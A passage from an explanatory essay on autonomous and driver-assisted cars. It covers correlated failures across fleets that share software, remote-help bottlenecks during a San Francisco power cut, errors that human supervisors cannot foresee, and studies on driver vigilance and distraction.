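The standard deviation is about 1 car with no correlation and about 10 with perfect correlation, although the average is the same. Real fleets fall between the two because cars arrive from different positions and in different traffic. If the fleet met one such site every week and the correlation were perfect, there would be a 41% chance that all 100 cars failed on at least one night in a year.

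Because the cars share software, one car driving into the closed lane makes a second more likely, so the crew behind the cones can't treat the first as a fluke. But shared software also lets staff mark the exit as closed for every other car once they notice the first mistake, which is much easier than warning 100 separate drivers. This depends on noticing quickly, and the seven entries on one day in May suggest that Waymo didn't always do so.

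Calling for help can also make many cars fail at once. If all 100 cars stopped at the cones and asked for help, and five helpers each needed a minute per car, the last car would get its answer after 20 minutes. Something similar happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings says that Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked the city while they waited for remote operators. Stopping is usually safer than guessing, except when the stopped cars block a fire engine.

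### Errors a supervisor can't foresee

In a car with driver assistance, the driver can make up for the network's lack of a lane concept, but only by taking over in time, which is easier when the driver can anticipate the network's mistakes. A driving instructor can usually guess where a learner will struggle because the instructor finds the same places difficult. Networks' errors overlap much less with people's, so a driver may relax on a clear, empty road where a tyre mark will cause the network to steer to one side.

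Experience with the car helps a driver anticipate its errors less than one might expect. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* notes that a car can behave very differently on the same piece of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. Some errors do repeat. The driver who died in Mountain View had told relatives about his car's error, but he wasn't watching when it happened again.

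Drivers can stay safe only by watching the road constantly, and people are bad at that. Cummings measured brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that it dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even when people did the driving themselves. IIHS warns that supervising automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that distraction played a part in 28.7% of reported crashes involving partly automated vehicles, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. Reporters may look harder for distraction when a car was steering itself, so the true difference could be smaller.

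Google encountered this problem more than ten years ago, when it lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them on the way. According to an account quoted in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), the company then gave up on designs that needed a human to take over occasionally and switched to a slow vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.
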